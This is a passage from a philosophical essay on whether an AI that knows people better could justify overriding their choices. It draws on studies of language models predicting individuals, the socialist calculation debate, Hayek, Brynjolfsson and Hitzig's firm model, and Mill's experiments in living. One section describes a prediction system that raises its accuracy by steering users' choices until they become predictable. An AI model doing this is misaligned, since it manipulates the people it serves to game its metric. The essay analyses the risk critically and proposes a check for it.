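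But the AI would then have to combine the copies' verdicts. The copy who runs the shop prefers the shop, and the copy who moved to Lisbon prefers Lisbon. To weigh one verdict against the other, the AI needs a rule, and the rule is not among the facts it has learned about her. If it asks her for one, she retains some authority, and her answer may depend on how the AI puts the question, which is Velleman's problem again. Rosati's worry about caring would get worse, because the more the AI adds to the model, the less the model resembles the woman whose good it is supposed to reveal.

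The critics may also be asking too much. Norlin thinks that Rosati never shows the ideal adviser to be impossible, and that an account based on everything a person is *capable* of knowing might survive her arguments. Gwern replies to Sobel that the informed self need not be infallible. A commenter on Gwern's essay points out that we don't need a theory of well-being to see that Alice, who spends the day reading a good book, has a better day than Bob, who spends it being beaten up by angry baboons. Another commenter suggests that when equally well-informed versions of a person disagree about two lives, the lives may be incomparable.

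If that is right, an AI could know that some options are bad for a person, such as losing all her savings to a fraud, because every reasonable way of weighing them gives the same answer. Where reasonable weightings disagree, there would be no answer for it to know. In such cases an outcome-only rule would not favour overriding her, at least if interference has any downside, because no improvement would offset it. The erosion argument is therefore strongest when applied to plain mistakes and weaker when applied to choices about what kind of person to become.

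### How well language models predict individuals

Researchers have measured how well language models predict what particular people will say and do, but not how well an AI knows what is good for them. Even the results on prediction are mixed.

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 Americans and had an AI interview each of them for two hours about their lives. They then gave a language model each transcript, averaging about 6,500 words, and asked it to answer as that person would. On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, the simulations matched the person's answer 68.85 per cent of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 81.25 per cent of the time. Dividing each simulation's accuracy by that participant's own consistency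 gives an average "normalised accuracy" of 0.85, compared with 0.71 for simulations built from demographic facts alone.

A score of 0.85 overstates how informative the interviews were. Park and colleagues have since revised the study with a 2026 model, Claude Opus 5.5. In the revision, always guessing the most common answer was right 59.3 per cent of the time. The interviews raised that to 69.4 per cent, and people repeated their own answers 79.5 per cent of the time. So two hours of conversation closed about half the gap between the accuracy possible without knowing anything about a person and the accuracy of predicting her from her own earlier answers. Adding survey answers to the interviews raised accuracy by about three more points.

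The revised study also had participants play five economic games, which involve sharing, trusting or cooperating with real money at stake. The interviews did not help predict how they played. The simulations missed by 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same error as predicting the average choice for everybody. Park and colleagues think interviews may reveal how people understand themselves without showing how they act when money or reputation is involved.

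Other researchers call such simulations digital twins. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes the most widely used data for building them, collected from 2,058 Americans who answered roughly 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and choices. Reported accuracy in early tests was about 0.72, or 0.88 after normalisation. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues then invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a certain article or apply for a certain job. To score a prediction's accuracy, they divided the gap between the predicted and real answers by the range of the scale, then subtracted the result from one. Predicting 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale of 1 to 7 therefore scores 0.833.

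The twins scored 0.748. A model given only demographic facts scored 0.746, a model given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. Peng and colleagues also checked whether people who gave higher answers had twins that gave higher answers, and found an average correlation of 0.197. Squaring that suggests the twins accounted for about 4 per cent of the differences between people.

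| Test | No individual data | With individual data | Person's own retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers, Park and colleagues, revised | 59.3% correct | 69.4% correct | 79.5% correct |
| Economic games, Park and colleagues, revised (lower is better) | 0.28 error | 0.28 error | 0.21 error |
| New studies, Peng and colleagues, accuracy | 0.734 | 0.748 | – |
| New studies, Peng and colleagues, correlation | 0.080 | 0.197 | – |

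These tests use different measures and models, so their results can't be compared directly, but the difference probably has something to do with how close the questions were to what the person had already said. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contain the answer to about one survey question in ten, and grounds for inferring it for about four in ten. Peng and colleagues deliberately asked about new things, and a decision to open a noodle shop is more like those.

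Other work from 2026 is consistent with this. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built personas from people's background and survey answers before 2023 and tested them on the same people's later answers. The personas helped match the spread of answers in the population but remained limited at predicting individuals. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that many models had low average errors on personality traits only because their predictions stayed close to what is typical, though GPT-4 was a partial exception. Such predictions score well because most people are near the average on most traits, but they fail for unusual people, who are the most likely to want something that other people's presumptions would forbid.

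Psychological experiments, by contrast, record many choices per person. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model further trained on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. For the tenth of participants kept back for testing, the model gave the choice a person actually made an average probability of about 64 per cent, against 56 per cent for the same model before this training and 57 per cent for psychologists' specialised models. These percentages are geometric means, calculated from average negative log-likelihoods of 0.44, 0.58 and 0.56 respectively.

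Centaur makes these predictions from what the same person did earlier in the experiment. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested it on three tasks where it had to continue from its own simulated choices instead, and found that its behaviour diverged systematically from people's. An AI that regularly overrode someone would have the same problem, because it would have fewer and fewer of her real choices to predict from.

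Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained 14 models smaller than Centaur on the same data. On new participants in familiar experiments, models about one per cent of Centaur's size could match it, which suggests that they had all reached roughly the limit of what is predictable in those experiments. On 18 new experiments, the models differed much more, the larger ones did better, and there was no sign of a limit. Bigger systems may therefore predict people in unfamiliar situations better than today's systems do.

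### Predicting answers and knowing welfare

Even a perfect score on these tests would not show that a system knew what was good for anybody. The researchers mark a prediction right when it matches what the person said or did, even if the person was mistaken. A perfect twin of the woman would share her belief that she will have her evenings free. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without modelling the thinking behind it, and the gap between behaviour and welfare is wider still. To test for knowledge of welfare, researchers would need an independent measure of how well people's lives went, and they would have to pick a theory of well-being to design one. They would also need to know how each person's life would have gone had they chosen differently, which they could at best estimate from other people.

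A system can also become more accurate without learning anything. Suppose a careers service predicts whether the woman will click on jobs in offices or in kitchens. She clicks on kitchens 60 per cent of the time, for reasons the service cannot detect, so its best strategy is to predict "kitchen" every time and be right 60 per cent of the time. If it shows her only badly paid kitchen jobs until she clicks on offices 90 per cent of the time, it can predict "office" every time and be right that often. In general, if she picks one of two options with probability *p*, the best fixed guess is right with probability max(*p*, 1 − *p*). The service can raise its score by learning why her choices vary, or by pushing *p* towards 0 or 1.

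If developers reward a system for accuracy and its outputs reach the people it predicts, training can favour outputs that make those people more predictable, even if nobody intends it. The models in the survey experiments above could not influence the participants this way, because the participants answered without seeing the predictions. A system that advises the same person every day would constantly have the opportunity to do so.

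On a simple desire theory, the service could count the change as a benefit, since she now gets what she wants more often. A full-information account gives her some protection, because we can ask whether she would have wanted her tastes to change this way had she known how it was happening. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI systems to actively support human flourishing, but they warn that such systems could push people towards a limited set of values in the name of benevolence. They would let users decide which goals the system pursues, but that would not be enough if the system had already shaped the goals users pick. A partial check would be to keep a comparison group whose choices the system predicts but whom it never advises. If only the people it advises become easier to predict, the system has probably been changing them as well as learning about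 them.

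## Dispersed knowledge and central planning, before and after AI

A system could predict one woman's choices perfectly and still not be able to tell whether the city could use another noodle shop. That depends on rents, the price of flour, other cooks' plans and what thousands of strangers want for supper. Hayek argued that no single mind could hold all of this. His argument came out of the socialist calculation debate, which was about whether a state that owned all the land and factories could decide sensibly what to make with them.

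### Mises on planning without prices

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises opened the debate with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), in which he imagined a state that owns all the means of production and gives people coupons for consumer goods. People could still trade these goods. A beer drinker would swap his soft drinks for more beer, and cigars would soon have a price in cigarettes. But steel, machine tools and coal mines would have no prices, because the state would own them all and nobody would buy or sell them.

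Mises used a railway to explain why that matters. A new line would make some transport cheaper, but building it would use up iron, coal, machines and labour. Planners can list these quantities, but they cannot subtract tons of iron from hours of work without a common unit. In a market economy, money prices provide one, and the price of iron reflects what other people would have done with it. Without such prices, Mises said, planners might know which goods people needed most and still not know the least wasteful way to make them.

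Some socialists proposed calculating value in hours of labour. Mises answered with two products, P and Q, that each take ten hours of labour in total. A unit of raw material takes one hour to produce. P uses two units of it plus eight hours of further work, and Q uses one unit plus nine hours. P and Q have the same value in labour hours, but P uses twice as much of the material, which matters if nature supplies only a limited amount.

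Mises allowed one exception, for an economy in which the same events kept recurring. It could take over the last set of market prices and keep using them, but he thought no real economy stands still. He also conceded that prices leave out things people do not trade, such as the beauty of a waterfall that a new waterworks would spoil, but he thought people could weigh these directly.

### Lange's planning board

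The Polish socialist economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 that planners could find the missing prices by trial and error. Consumers would spend their incomes as they liked. Managers of state firms would have to produce at the lowest cost and expand output until the cost of the last unit equaled its price. A Central Planning Board would start with prices "chosen at random" and then watch what happened.

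Suppose the Board prices steel at 50 a ton, and managers order 120 tons while the mills offer 90. The Board raises the price to 60. Managers now order 105 tons and the mills offer 105, so the Board keeps that price. It has matched supply to demand without listing all the uses of steel. Lange proposed this method in response to Mises's challenge.

According to Jacek Kochanowicz's introduction to a 1990 edition of Mises's essay, Hayek objected in 1940 that Lange had not explained what would motivate managers or stop them from cheating. To find out whether a manager had chosen the cheapest method, the Board would have to compare it with methods he had not used, which would take a very large number of controllers.

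Lange later came to think that even trial and error was unnecessary. In a 1967 essay, reproduced on the website Calculemus, he wrote that his answer to Hayek would now be to solve the equations on an electronic computer, which would take less than a second. In 1962 Victor Glushkov had already proposed a nationwide computer network for planning the Soviet economy, but the authorities balked at the price, according to Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, so it was never tested.

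A computer can solve equations only if somebody supplies the numbers. In Lange's earlier scheme, the Central Planning Board could at least learn them from orders and surpluses.

### Hayek and the price of tin

Hayek's best-known essay, *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), is about where a central planner's numbers would come from. Hayek granted that if one mind had all the relevant information about resources and preferences, finding the best plan would be purely a matter of logic. But nobody has all that information, which exists only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" in many people's heads.

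Hayek was thinking mainly of facts about particular times and places. A panel of experts might hold the best scientific knowledge, he said, but economic life also depends on these local facts. One person knows that a machine is standing idle. A shipper makes his living by filling cargo ships that would otherwise sail half empty. Such facts change daily, and Hayek thought that economic problems arise only because things change. Official statistics also omit these facts, because statisticians lump together items that differ in location or quality, and a particular decision may depend on those differences.

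So the decision has to go to the "man on the spot". But he knows little about the rest of the economy, and almost anything that happens there could affect what he should do. Hayek argued that prices give him the information he needs, and used the example of tin to show how.

Suppose tin costs 20 a kilo and a mine closes. A few dealers hear about it and bid the price up to 26. A cannery can line its tins with another material for 23 per kilo of tin saved, so it now switches. A solder maker, to whom a kilo of tin is worth 40, keeps buying. The cannery's switch makes the other material scarcer and raises its price, so people who use it start looking for substitutes too. Nobody directs any of this, and almost none of the buyers have heard of the mine, but the remaining tin goes to those who will pay most for it.

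The cannery learns from the price how much other people would give for the tin it is using, but not why. The price would have risen in the same way if someone had invented a new use for tin, and Hayek thought it very significant that the cause makes no difference to the cannery.

He was right about that day's purchases, but the cause can matter for longer plans. To decide whether to replace its machinery, the cannery needs to know whether the shortage will last a month or twenty years, and a strike and an exhausted mine can raise today's price equally. Prices for future delivery help a little. A price also leaves out who wants the tin and what for, so a hospital and a toy maker who would each pay 26 count the same. Like Mises's money calculations, it leaves out anything that nobody trades. Hayek marveled that tens of thousands of people move in the right direction at all, and did not claim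 that their adjustments were perfect.

He also said it was "just conceptually possible" that one mind with all the information could arrive at the same result. That fits his concession about omniscience in *The Constitution of Liberty*, and it means his case depends on what stops a planner from getting all the information.

### Four obstacles

People often speak of "the knowledge problem" as one thing. A planner who wanted to run the city's noodle shops would face at least four problems:

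- computing: working out the best plan from facts already in hand
- collecting: getting the facts to the planner before they go out of date
- putting tacit knowledge into words: a cook may know by the smell when the stock is ready and be unable to write down how
- getting truthful reports: a cook who wants a larger gas ration has a reason to exaggerate how much she needs

Lange's computer would help only with computing. Hayek's 1945 essay is mostly about collecting knowledge, and his complaint about Lange's managers concerned whether they would report truthfully. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the classic statement of the problem of tacit knowledge: "we can know more than we can tell".

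A planner can overcome one of these obstacles and still face the others. A complete and truthful file on every shop would be useless to a planner who could not process it. A perfect computer fed with exaggerated requests for gas would produce a plan that fit the requests but not the city's actual needs.

### How little a market needs to be told

Leonid Hurwicz, who had studied with Hayek, found a way to measure how much information an economic system uses. *How Much Information Do Markets Require?* (Albrecht 2023) explains the measure with an example of six traders. Three buyers value an item at $3, $2 and $1, and three sellers have costs of $0, $1 and $2. Each trader knows only their own value or cost.

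An oracle who knows everything announces a price of $1.50 and a trade for each person. The buyers at $3 and $2 each buy one item, the sellers at $0 and $1 each sell one, and the other two do nothing. Each trader checks the announcement against their own figure and agrees, so an outsider can be sure that the price clears the market. The message needs only six numbers, one price and five trades, because purchases must equal sales and the sixth trade can be worked out from the others.

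The same count works for larger markets. With *n* traders and *l* goods, including money, the oracle has to announce *l* − 1 prices and (*n* − 1)(*l* − 1) trades, which comes to

*n*(*l* − 1).

With six traders, one good and money, the market's message contains 6 × 1 = 6 numbers. Mount and Reiter proved in 1974 that no system that reliably reaches efficient outcomes can use a smaller message. Jordan proved in 1982 that, among such systems that leave nobody worse off than if they had not traded, only the competitive market uses a message this small.

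Albrecht's example is too small to show that a market reduces how much information people must communicate, since the traders could also have reported their six valuations. The reduction appears when people want many goods in varying amounts. A full report would then have to include each person's ranking of every possible combination of goods, while the market's message grows only in proportion to the number of traders and goods.

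The proofs rest on strong assumptions. Traders must know what they want, take prices as given and answer honestly. Their trades must have no side effects on other people, and their preferences must be suitably well behaved. The proofs also have to rule out packing several numbers into one. An outcome counts as efficient if nobody could gain without somebody else losing, so a very unequal outcome can be efficient. The message confirms a price that the oracle has already found, but doesn't provide a way to find one.

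Albrecht concludes that AI cannot change the comparison, because the most a planner could do is copy the market. This is mathematically correct, but it weakens the case for planning less than he suggests. The mathematics shows that a market uses the smallest possible message, but not how much harder a larger one would be to send. Extra information was very hard to send when officials sent paper forms to Moscow, but a planner who can transmit data almost effortlessly can use larger messages than necessary. Lange's Board could also have used the market's own messages, since managers would have seen prices and replied with quantities.

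### Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model

The collapse of communism discredited central planning for over a generation (Boettke, Candela and Truitt, *The Socialist Calculation Debate*, 2024), but AI has reopened the question of whether it could work. In a 2023 essay for Project Syndicate, the economist Daron Acemoglu asked whether AI might make central planning more efficient than markets. He thought this was only a superficial challenge to Hayek, who cared about adapting to change and creating information as well as processing it. He also distrusted planners' motives, however good their data. He thought the deeper challenge was that markets themselves might stop being decentralised, because a few corporations were developing the leading models and much of humanity might come to get its information from the same one.

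Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, built a formal model of businesses in which AI shifts control towards the centre. They ask whether local managers or headquarters should own the assets of, for example, a chain of cafés.

The argument starts from a standard theory of why ownership matters. No contract can cover everything that might happen, so the owner decides whatever the contract leaves open. Someone who owns nothing has little bargaining power when the parties divide the income, and so has less reason to put in effort beforehand.

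Two managers and a headquarters first agree who will own the cafés. Each then puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they divide the income using the Shapley value, a formula that gives each party the average of what it adds when the parties join one at a time, taken over all possible orders. In half of the orders, a manager joins before headquarters and adds only what she can earn alone. In a sixth, she joins after headquarters but before the other manager. In the remaining third, she joins last.

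Let *v* be what a little more effort by one manager adds when she works with headquarters and her own café. Two other numbers matter:

- λ, the gain from coordination: the factor by which *v* rises when headquarters directs both cafés together
- α, her autonomy: the share of *v*, from 0 to 1, that she could produce with her café but without headquarters

What she gains from completing the group is the same whoever owns the cafés, so it drops out of the comparison. If headquarters owns both cafés, the rest of her reward for effort is λ*v*/6, because without a café she can earn nothing alone. If she owns hers, it is *v*/6 + α*v*/2. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when

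λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters also has at least as much reason to make an effort when it owns the cafés, so central ownership produces more in total whenever this condition holds. For it to hold, coordination has to multiply the value of a manager's effort by more than 1.6 if she could produce a fifth of the value alone, and by more than 2.5 if she could produce half of it alone.

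Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's local knowledge as a second asset, which only the manager can own, and assume that a café earns nothing without it. When headquarters owns both buildings and bargains with one manager, the other building is useless because somebody else owns the knowledge needed to run it. The manager's reward under central ownership therefore no longer depends on λ and falls to *v*/6. Headquarters has the same incentives either way, but the manager has stronger ones if she owns her café, so local ownership is better however much the cafés might have gained from coordination.

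AI changes this result in two ways. First, it codifies knowledge, turning it into something people can store and copy. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to digitised records, systems that learn skills from recordings of experts at work, and patterns in data that no human could have found. A shopkeeper might once have been the only person who knew that a customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but now a distant head office can find out from its sales data. Once headquarters can own both the café and the knowledge needed to run it, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again. But they also note that if what headquarters knows becomes easy to copy, a local café might be able to manage without headquarters.

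The other change is in processing capacity. Suppose there are *N* cafés and headquarters can handle only *K* of them at once, so that only those *K* benefit from coordination. If the cafés are alike, central ownership is better when

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

For a chain of 21 cafés whose managers have an autonomy of 0.2, the condition works out like this:

| Cafés headquarters can handle | λ must be more than |
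|---|---|
| 3 | 8.54 |
| 7 | 3.66 |
| 21 | 1.22 |

To justify owning all 21 cafés, a headquarters that can handle only three would need enormous gains from coordination, while one that can handle them all needs a gain of 22 per cent. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig conclude that as AI improves, centralising decision rights becomes more efficient, especially where decisions depend heavily on one another. They expect larger firms, more concentrated industries and less autonomy for local managers, and they worry about the political power that could follow.

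### From a café chain to an economy

Efficiency in this conclusion means the total income of the three parties. They choose the ownership arrangement together at the start and share the proceeds, so nobody in the model overrides anyone else's choice. A manager also has no chance to lie about what she knows, because headquarters has her knowledge once it is codified. The model therefore covers the problems of computing, collecting and tacit knowledge, but not the problem of getting truthful reports.

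It also assumes that everybody can measure income. A café chain can do this because it buys flour and hires waiters at market prices. Mises observed in 1920 that publicly owned firms could keep sensible accounts only because they operated within a market. A firm that plans successfully inside a market is therefore weak evidence that a planner could replace the market.

The same caution applies to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's historical evidence. In the 1980s the Mrs. Fields cookie chain used a computer system at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, when to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each would stock. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. This evidence fits the model, but most of it predates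 modern AI, market share can rise for many other reasons, and a large chain can still leave many decisions to its store managers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say the trends need not predict what more powerful AI will do.

In *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, Zou (2025) accepts that AI strengthens the case for planning within firms, platforms and governments, but he thinks such planning works best with a competitive market around it.

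### What AI does to each obstacle

Computers have become much faster. In a foreword to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay, the former Soviet economist Yuri Maltsev repeated a quip that computers would need 30,000 years to produce a full and consistent plan for the next year. Fifteen doublings of speed would reduce that to less than a year, and the fastest computers have sped up by more than that since 1990. The figure was only a joke, and Hayek's present-day followers mostly do not rest their case on computing. Dapprich and Greenwood, in *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate*, complain that these followers treat huge advances in computing as irrelevant, and argue that the advances matter to whether planning is feasible.

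AI surely makes a difference to collecting dispersed knowledge. Statisticians lumped different things together partly because no official could read a separate report on every machine in the country, and an AI might be able to. Acemoglu quotes Hayek's remark that this kind of knowledge "cannot enter into statistics" and infers that even an all-powerful language model could not deal with it, but a log of every sale may preserve facts that an average leaves out.

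Any planner would face some delay, because no signal travels faster than light. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention trading programs, which gain from being near the exchange, and vehicles on Mars, which have to act on their own. A few decisions will therefore always be out of a central planner's reach, though a business such as a noodle shop can usually tolerate a half-second delay.

Tacit knowledge is harder to judge. The Cosmos Institute essay describes a bank manager whose client asks for more time to repay a loan. Something in his posture and the rhythm of his speech makes her uneasy, but she could not list the cues. A model trained on enough video might detect them too, and the essay acknowledges a precedent. Polanyi had said that no amount of schooling in the theory of the motorcar could replace a driver's skill, but there are now very capable self-driving cars.

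The essay answers that driving mostly involves seeing and moving, while the manager is interpreting another person's intentions, with her own reputation at stake. It adds that somebody always decides what to record, so the system inherits human judgements about what matters. The claim about interpretation may well hold for current systems, but driving would once have seemed just as safe an example of something machines could not do. Even if the claim about recording is true of every system, it does not follow that the manager should decide, because a system can inherit people's judgements and apply them more reliably than they do.

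Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list things that people still do better than AI, such as folding laundry, reading faces and dealing with rare cases or unusual preferences. They point out that relying on this list means betting that AI will stay worse at these things. The results on predicting individuals suggest that unusual preferences are hard for AI now, but Hayek's argument does not show that they will stay hard.

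Getting people to report truthfully is a different kind of problem. In Albrecht's example, if planners ask residents what a road is worth to them and charge them that amount, residents will say they do not care about roads. Faster computers do not remove this incentive, though better rules sometimes can. For example, in an auction where the highest bidder pays only the second-highest bid, nobody gains by bidding less than the item is worth to them. But such rules do not exist for every case.

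Instead of asking people what they want, an AI might infer it from what they do. That would work only as long as they did not know about it. If the cook discovers that her gas ration depends on how much she burned last month, she will leave the stove on to get a larger ration. Zou calls this metric gaming. Any planner whose decisions people care about faces this problem, however intelligent it is, unless it can detect every pretence. Detecting them all would require constant surveillance, and even a rule that considers only outcomes would have to count how people feel about living under that surveillance. The problem would also shrink if machines with no interests of their own ran the shops, but this assumes the machines would reliably do as they are told.

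### Knowledge that comes from exchange

Hayek's followers also reply that some of the knowledge a planner needs does not exist before people trade. In *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, Boettke and Candela (2023) argue that computation cannot replace the competitive process by which markets discover things. They take the term "technosocialism" from King and Petty and use it for a socialism that relies on advanced computing and AI. An extract in P2P Foundation's *Problem with Technosocialism* shows that they do not dispute its aims and ask only whether it could achieve them.

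Their reasoning goes back to Mises, who argued that engineers can list every railway that could be built, but choosing which are worth building requires prices for iron and land, and those prices come from owners who trade. The economist Lynne Kiesling, in Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation*, adds that data are left behind when people judge trade-offs, and that a machine that processes the data has not made those judgements. Zou similarly says that simulated prices are not market prices.

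Even a good simulation of a market depends on records of what people actually buy. Suppose a planner asks 100 people whether they would pay 12 for noodles at midnight. Forty say yes, but when a shop opens, only 15 come. Those 15 gave up money they could have spent on something else, which nobody had to do to say yes. An AI might still have predicted the 15 correctly from records of what people paid for late suppers in other cities. But those records exist because people there were free to buy or not. If the AI replaced all markets, it would get no new records of that kind, and its predictions would get worse as tastes and costs changed.

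That limits any planner that learns from people's choices. It is a much stronger objection to replacing every market than to taking over only some industries.

The Cosmos Institute essay argues that exchange also changes the people who take part. Sony launched the Walkman in 1979 although its surveys had found no demand for a tape player that could not record. Its co-founder Akio Morita had noticed people carrying large stereos to the beach and guessed that the Walkman would sell. People came to want it partly because it existed, so on this view no survey could have found the demand in advance. But an AI planner could also make guesses, and could test an unfamiliar product by selling it in one city. The example shows that someone has to experiment, but not that it has to be a free individual.

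The essay's last objection is that an economy changes as people respond to forecasts about it. If a planner forecasts that a street will become popular, and landlords hear of it, rents go up and the forecast is wrong. AI could make this worse, because landlords, tenants and suppliers might all use their own systems to anticipate the planner and one another. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that machines would multiply the contingencies that other machines have to account for, and they compare this to a race in which everyone must run to stay in place. A future AI would therefore have to plan an economy full of other AIs. The difficulty would apply to any planner whose subjects had machines about as good as its own, but not to a planner that was far ahead of its subjects or also controlled their machines.

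Even then, the planner could not forecast the free economy exactly and reproduce its results, but it might still produce other results that were good, or better. A rule that judges only outcomes would have to compare the two. The instability of markets makes that comparison uncertain but does not settle which results are better.

The essay admits that future systems might overcome all of its objections, but replies that nobody has built such systems and that the burden of proof lies with those who expect them. That is a good answer to anyone who proposes AI planning now, but it does not address what would follow if such a system existed. The essay's remark about risk is more useful for that question. An entrepreneur who bets wrongly loses her own capital, but a society that dismantles its price system makes one bet on behalf of everyone and may be unable to reverse it. A rule that considers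 only outcomes therefore gives us a reason to be cautious about any planner that might be mistaken.

### When the one on the spot is a machine

Hayek wrote about the "man on the spot" because in 1945 only people could know the facts he had in mind. Suppose a noodle shop now has cameras, a record of every sale and an AI that orders the flour, sets the prices and decides when to call in staff. The AI has more information about its corner than any cook. When flour gets more expensive, the shop uses less, as the cannery did with tin, even if the AI has no information about the cause. A city full of such shops, each with its own AI, would be as decentralised as Hayek could have wished, although no human in it made business decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig consider an economy like this, in which only machines decide. They give slow signals and unforeseen events as reasons to decentralise it,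 but not human freedom.

Even before AI, the argument from dispersed knowledge had a gap, because having authority over how work is done is different from being free to leave. Debbi Fields, who co-founded the cookie chain, said that her managers' job was to carry out the plan, not make it. This did not take away anyone's liberty, since a manager who disliked the plan could leave and open her own shop. Hayek connected the use of knowledge to liberty by praising the price system for letting each person choose a pursuit and "consequently freely use his own knowledge and skill". If an AI knows more than the manager about running a shop, that reason for letting her run one is weaker.

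The café manager's knowledge also gave her bargaining power. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, headquarters has to share the income with her partly because it cannot run the café without what she knows. Her position weakens when headquarters can copy her knowledge, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect people in general to lose bargaining power for the same reason. An AI that learned everybody's trade could therefore weaken one of the reasons for not overriding people and also make them easier to override.

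Hayek's argument for local decisions needs a further premise about people before it can support human freedom. The most natural one is already in his essay, where he says that resources serve "ends whose relative importance only these individuals know". A machine might be best at working out how to make noodles and where to sell them, but there is no reason to make any unless somebody wants to eat them. On this premise, people would still need to be free to choose what to buy, where to work and how to live even if they no longer managed production, because those choices show which ends production should serve.

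But this is close to the best-judge argument again. If an AI knew the woman's ends as well as she does, it could do her shopping, and perhaps choose her work, and prices would still reflect what she wants. Dispersed knowledge adds one difficulty that does not arise for a single life. The planner would have to know everybody's ends at once and decide how much the toy maker's need for tin matters compared with the hospital's. A market gives the tin to whoever will pay more, and the planner could not tell from perfect knowledge of each person's good whether to do the same.

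Another possible premise is that people want human beings to make certain decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect many people to go on wanting a human judge, pilot or therapist even if a machine could do the work as well. A rule based only on outcomes can count that wish, but only as one preference among others, and the wish would carry less weight if people got used to the machines. If it matters that the woman decides for herself, even if she wouldn't mind losing the decision, the reason must be something other than the dispersal of knowledge.

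## Experiments in living and knowledge nobody yet has

In chapter III of *On Liberty*, Mill argues that people need freedom to find out whether new ways of living would make them happier. If no neighbourhood has ever tried working nights and eating supper together at two in the morning, nobody knows whether people would be happier living that way, so a planner has nobody to ask. This differs from the case of a cook who can smell when the stock is ready, because she already has the knowledge, even if she can't explain how she does it.

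Mill's argument starts from human error, which he had already used in chapter II to defend free opinion. In his summary of that chapter, quoted in *Is John Stuart Mill's On Liberty Obsolete?* (Blasi 2024), Mill says that a silenced opinion may be true, and that even a false one often contains part of the truth. He adds that a wholly true opinion turns into a prejudice, or loses its meaning, if nobody contests it. An AI that knew the truth would weaken the case for tolerating an opinion because it might be true, but people could still hold what the AI told them as a prejudice.

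Chapter III extends this reasoning to conduct. While people are imperfect, Mill says, it is useful to have "different experiments of living", and "the worth of different modes of life should be proved practically" whenever anyone thinks fit to try them, so long as they do so at their own risk. He treats custom as evidence of what experience has taught other people, so it deserves some deference. But their experience may have been too narrow, they may have misread it, or its lessons may not suit the person now choosing. If every woman in the noodle cook's family kept a salaried job and was content, that gives her some reason to keep hers, though not a strong one if none of them ever tried anything else.

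Mill thought only a few people would find anything that improved on established practice. Others could not be relied on to back those few, because unoriginal minds "cannot feel the use of" originality until it has opened their eyes. He therefore wanted people to have the freest possible scope to try uncustomary things, so that it would become clear in time which of them should become customs. Gifted people could claim the freedom to point out the way, but not the power to compel others to follow it, because he thought that power would stunt the others and corrupt the leader.

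Mill also put a condition on the argument, calling diversity a good until people become far better at seeing every side of a question. A machine with that ability might supply what he thought people lacked, though it would not make them more capable themselves.

### Mill's breakdown as an experiment

It is not obvious how living could test an idea of the good. For example, no measurement of people's pleasure could disprove the belief that pleasure is the only good. Elizabeth Anderson's *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living* (1991) explains how living can test such a belief, using Mill's own life as its main example.

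Jeremy Bentham's theory of happiness shaped Mill's education. According to *Poetry, Pushpin and the Non-Instrumental Valuing of Nature*, Bentham thought that pleasures do not differ in quality and that the link between a pleasure and its object is arbitrary. If so, a teacher can attach pleasure to almost anything. Mill's father, James Mill, held that education should attach it to whatever benefits everybody, and Mill's teachers did this with praise and blame, reward and punishment. From 1821, when he first read Bentham, Mill identified his own happiness with reforming the world.

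Mill writes in his *Autobiography* that in the autumn of 1826, when he was twenty, he asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he hoped for came about that instant, and realised that he would not. For months he took no pleasure in anything. He explained this by saying that analysis separates ideas joined only by habit, and that he had learned to analyse everything, including his own attachments. He still believed that caring about other people was the surest source of happiness, but believing this "did not give me the feeling".

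He began to recover about half a year later, when he read the memoirs of the French writer Marmontel and cried at a passage about a boy whose father has died. In 1828 he read Wordsworth's poems and found that they helped him cultivate his feelings, which his education had neglected.

On Anderson's reading, this experience counts against Bentham's theory because it could neither explain Mill's crisis nor get him out of it. The theory measures pleasures only by quantity, but she argues that the higher pleasures are more than sensations. To feel them is to take pleasure in recognising that something is excellent, such as a beautiful landscape or a noble act. Someone who thinks of the landscape only as a source of pleasant feeling no longer sees it as excellent, and so loses that kind of pleasure. The theory therefore undermines itself when people live by it. Mill's later view, which ranks some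 pleasures above others and treats cultivating feeling as part of a good life, explains both why he broke down and why poetry helped.

Schliesser (2024), in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*, describes this test as "first-person-ish". He quotes Anderson's requirement that a conception of the good give a person a self-understanding that is "personally compelling" and can explain and resolve their predicament. James Mill had set up the experiment, but his son could refute the theory because he lived through the crisis and found that the theory offered no remedy.

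An AI might still learn the result. That winter Mill kept up his usual work and even gave speeches at a debating society, so an observer who looked only at what he did might have thought him well. An AI that read his private notes and monitored his sleep might have noticed the depression, and perhaps even predicted it. But it would have been predicting what living by the theory did to him, and if nobody had ever lived that way, it would have had no such case to learn from.

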